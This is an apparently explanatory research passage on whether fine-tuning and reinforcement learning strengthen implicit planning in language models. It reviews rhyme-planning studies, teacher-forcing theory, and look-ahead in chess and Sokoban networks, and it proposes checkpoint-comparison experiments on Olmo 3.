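Hanna and Ameisen found that tuning slightly reduced Qwen-3 models' recall of "an" but greatly improved their recall of "is" in the counting task. The base models gave the right number of animals even after the wrong verb, so arithmetic didn't cause their trouble with "is". Only the tuned models were instructed to repeat and complete the sentence, but this difference is also an unlikely cause, because the researchers found that removing the instruction had little effect.

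The improvement could come from more planning or from a stronger preference for the same plan. As with "a" and "an", recall doesn't capture a preference too weak to change the top-ranked word, so tuning could have raised recall just by strengthening a preference the base model already had. Hanna and Ameisen examined only the outputs of the base models, so their feature experiments on tuned models can't show which explanation is right.

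### What each "instruct" model went through

None of these comparisons isolates reinforcement learning. The label "instruct" covers several kinds of training, which developers usually combine.

| Tuned models | Main training after the base model |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 | Imitating answers, many from a larger model, then reinforcement learning |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | Imitating answers, including the best-scored of several samples, and DPO |
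| Qwen-3, up to 14 billion parameters | Distillation, which means learning to match the outputs of larger tuned models |
| Qwen3 32B | Imitating written reasoning, then reinforcement learning |

The Gemma models learned through both imitation and RL, so comparing them with their base versions measures the combined effect. The same applies to Nainani and colleagues' programming results. The smaller Qwen3 models learned from larger RL-tuned models, so they may have picked up the effects of RL without being trained with it themselves. Qwen3 32B was trained with RL, but it is the only model in Maar and colleagues' study without a public base version.

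The Llama models had preference tuning, not reinforcement learning in the usual sense. If they follow the general pattern that Maar and colleagues report, models can score higher on these planning measures without that kind of reinforcement learning. However, training on the best-scored of several samples is somewhat like reinforcement learning, because the model learns partly from text like its own.

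### Why training on a model's own text might encourage planning

There is still a theoretical reason to expect reinforcement learning to have an effect of its own. Training on existing text uses *teacher forcing*, in which the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that teacher forcing prevents a model from learning to look ahead on some tasks.

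Their example is a map in which several separate paths lead away from a starting point. The model must write out the path to a given goal. Only the first step is difficult, because the model has to work out which path ends at the goal. After that, each point leads to only one other.

*The Factorization Curse* (2024) explains how teacher forcing provides a shortcut. During training, the model always receives the correct previous point, so it can predict the next one by looking up a single connection. It can get nearly every token right without looking ahead, and so never learn to make the first choice. With five paths, such a model picks the right one only a fifth of the time.

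Bachmann and Nagarajan found that both transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network, failed on this task, even though it is easy to learn. In preliminary experiments, training the models to predict several tokens ahead seemed to solve the problem.

Verse allows a similar shortcut. If the training text already contains "His hunger was like a starving", a model can predict "rabbit" without having prepared for it. But anticipating the rhyme also helps a model predict the middle of the line, so teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan verse without removing it.

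In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model has to continue from its own words, and a middle that leaves no good rhyme lowers the reward for the whole answer. In its basic form, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights for each token *a*, written after a text *s*, in proportion to

(R − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here R is the reward for the complete answer, b is the average reward, and the last factor is the change in weights that would make *a* more likely. In the earlier example with words A and B, a line ended in a rhyme with probability 0.1 after A, 0.5 after B and 0.26 on average. With a reward of 1 for a rhyme, the average value of R − b is −0.16 after A and 0.24 after B. Reinforcement learning therefore makes A less likely and B more likely, even though A is more common in ordinary text.

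Still, a model that had only learned a habit of writing words like B would get the same reward as one that planned. The algorithm can reinforce only what the model already writes sometimes, and training with rewards for correct mathematics or working programs is unlikely to improve rhyming.

Hanna and Ameisen hypothesize that reinforcement learning increases the pressure to plan. The slight fall in recall of "an" after tuning doesn't support this hypothesis, but it is only weak evidence against it because their main models learned mostly by distillation.

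### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

Networks that play games provide clearer evidence of planning. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that chooses moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. They removed the program's external search, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass. They tested it on about 22,500 puzzles that it had solved but a weaker version had not.

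The network represents each square of the board separately, much as a language model represents each token. The researchers altered its activations on the square where the same player would move next, after the opponent's reply. This reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from two squares that they expected to matter, the largest effect from altering any other square averaged 0.55. Probes of the network also predicted the later move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for probes of a network with random weights.

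This resembles forward and backward planning in that a representation of a later move affects the choice of an earlier one. But it isn't direct evidence about reinforcement learning, because the network learned by imitating games from an earlier model that used an explicit search. Jenner and colleagues point out that this objective is similar to the usual training of such systems, in which the network also learns to match the results of a search. Their finding suggests that a network can learn to look ahead from examples produced by a planner. Base language models could learn to do so in the same way, since people plan what they write.

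Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work and found that the same network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It appeared to consider several possible lines of play, though its look-ahead varied widely between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines whether a chess network prefers a wrong move because look-ahead has failed or because learned preferences have overridden it. The paper's subtitle gives the second explanation. If that is right, a network can compute a good plan without following it, which must be possible if tuning works by giving more weight to existing plans.

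The best evidence that reinforcement learning can create planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game through 250 million moves of reinforcement learning, without a built-in simulator to predict the effects of its moves.

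The researchers trained small probes to read the directions in which the network would later move and push boxes. Combined across the whole board, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes improved when the network had extra time to compute before moving, and in some examples it replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked.

The researchers tested whether the routes affected the network's behaviour by building levels with a short and a long solution and altering the activations to favour the long one.

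| Route changed | Success with probe directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The player's route | 90 to 99% | 28 to 34% |
| A box's route | 56 to 81% | 4 to 32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. Bush and colleagues also examined versions of the network saved after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. Versions whose activations predicted future moves more accurately also gained more from extra computing time, so the internal plans and the planning-like behaviour developed together.

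These results show that reinforcement learning can produce internal planning where there was none before. They are weaker evidence about its effect on a language model, which may already plan before tuning begins. Sokoban also rewards long-range planning directly, while a language model can earn most of its reward without preparing a rhyme. The Sokoban network runs three rounds of computation before each move and stores information about each square in a matching location in the network, which makes its plans unusually easy to find. Jenner and colleagues say that their chess results don't allow immediate conclusions about language models either.

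### Testing one model after each stage of training

To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers need versions of the same model saved before and after that stage. Olmo 3 is suitable because its developers released versions from each training stage. Karouzos and colleagues used these versions to study output diversity. Tülu 3, which starts from a Llama base model, also has public versions saved after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

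Every version would complete the same first lines. A base model works best with a plain heading such as "A rhyming couplet:", while a tuned model is better suited to a user's request. The researcher should therefore test the tuned versions in both formats to avoid mistaking an effect of the format for an effect of training.

The researcher also has to switch off written reasoning so that the test measures only implicit planning. Hanna and Ameisen did this with a command in the prompt. When tracing the counting task, they also began the model's answer with an empty reasoning section. But answering without written reasoning is unusual for models trained to reason at length, so Olmo 3's Instruct versions are a better choice for the main comparison than its Think versions.

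The researcher would measure each version's rhyme score and run the regeneration test with a control, using the same base model to complete all the lines. Comparing the versions before and after reinforcement learning would then show whether that stage changed the lines. With 1,000 first lines, one second line for each and scores near 30 per cent, this comparison would reliably detect a difference of about 8 percentage points. Detecting a 3-point difference would require about 7,300 first lines. Using the same first lines for every version should reduce these numbers somewhat.

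The next step is to exchange activations between versions. The researcher runs the first line through one version, copies the activations at its last word and newline into another version, layer by layer, and lets the second version write the next line. With invented numbers, the regeneration scores above their controls might be:

| Source of the first-line activations | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
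|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10 points | 22 points |
| After reinforcement learning | 12 points | 24 points |

The columns show which version writes the second line. Changing that version adds 12 points, while changing the first-line activations adds only 2. In this example, reinforcement learning has hardly changed what the model prepares at the end of the first line. It has mainly changed how the model uses that information, or what it computes while writing the second line. Exchanging activations at positions within the second line would help distinguish these possibilities.

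The exchange works only if both versions represent information in much the same way. This is plausible because each version starts from the weights of the one before. Nainani and colleagues relied on a similar assumption when they used auxiliary networks trained on base Gemma 2 2B to study its tuned version. The researcher can check the assumption by exchanging activations on ordinary prose. If it holds, the model's predictions should change very little.

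Even these models might reveal little about verse if their training never rewarded it. Olmo 3's RL-Zero versions, for example, have no earlier tuning to complicate the comparison, but they received no reward for creative writing. A more direct experiment would use reinforcement learning to reward one copy of a base model for good rhyming couplets. A second copy would learn to imitate the first copy's couplets. Both would see similar verse, but only the first would learn from the results of its own choices. If the second copy planned just as well, training on the model's own text would not be necessary for better planning.

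Saving both copies at regular intervals, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban network, would show how any change develops. If the rhyme representation at the end of the first line is already strong when training starts, and only its effect on the middle of the second line grows, training is giving more weight to an existing plan. If the representation becomes stronger or appears earlier, and the middle of the second line changes with it, training is adding to the planning.
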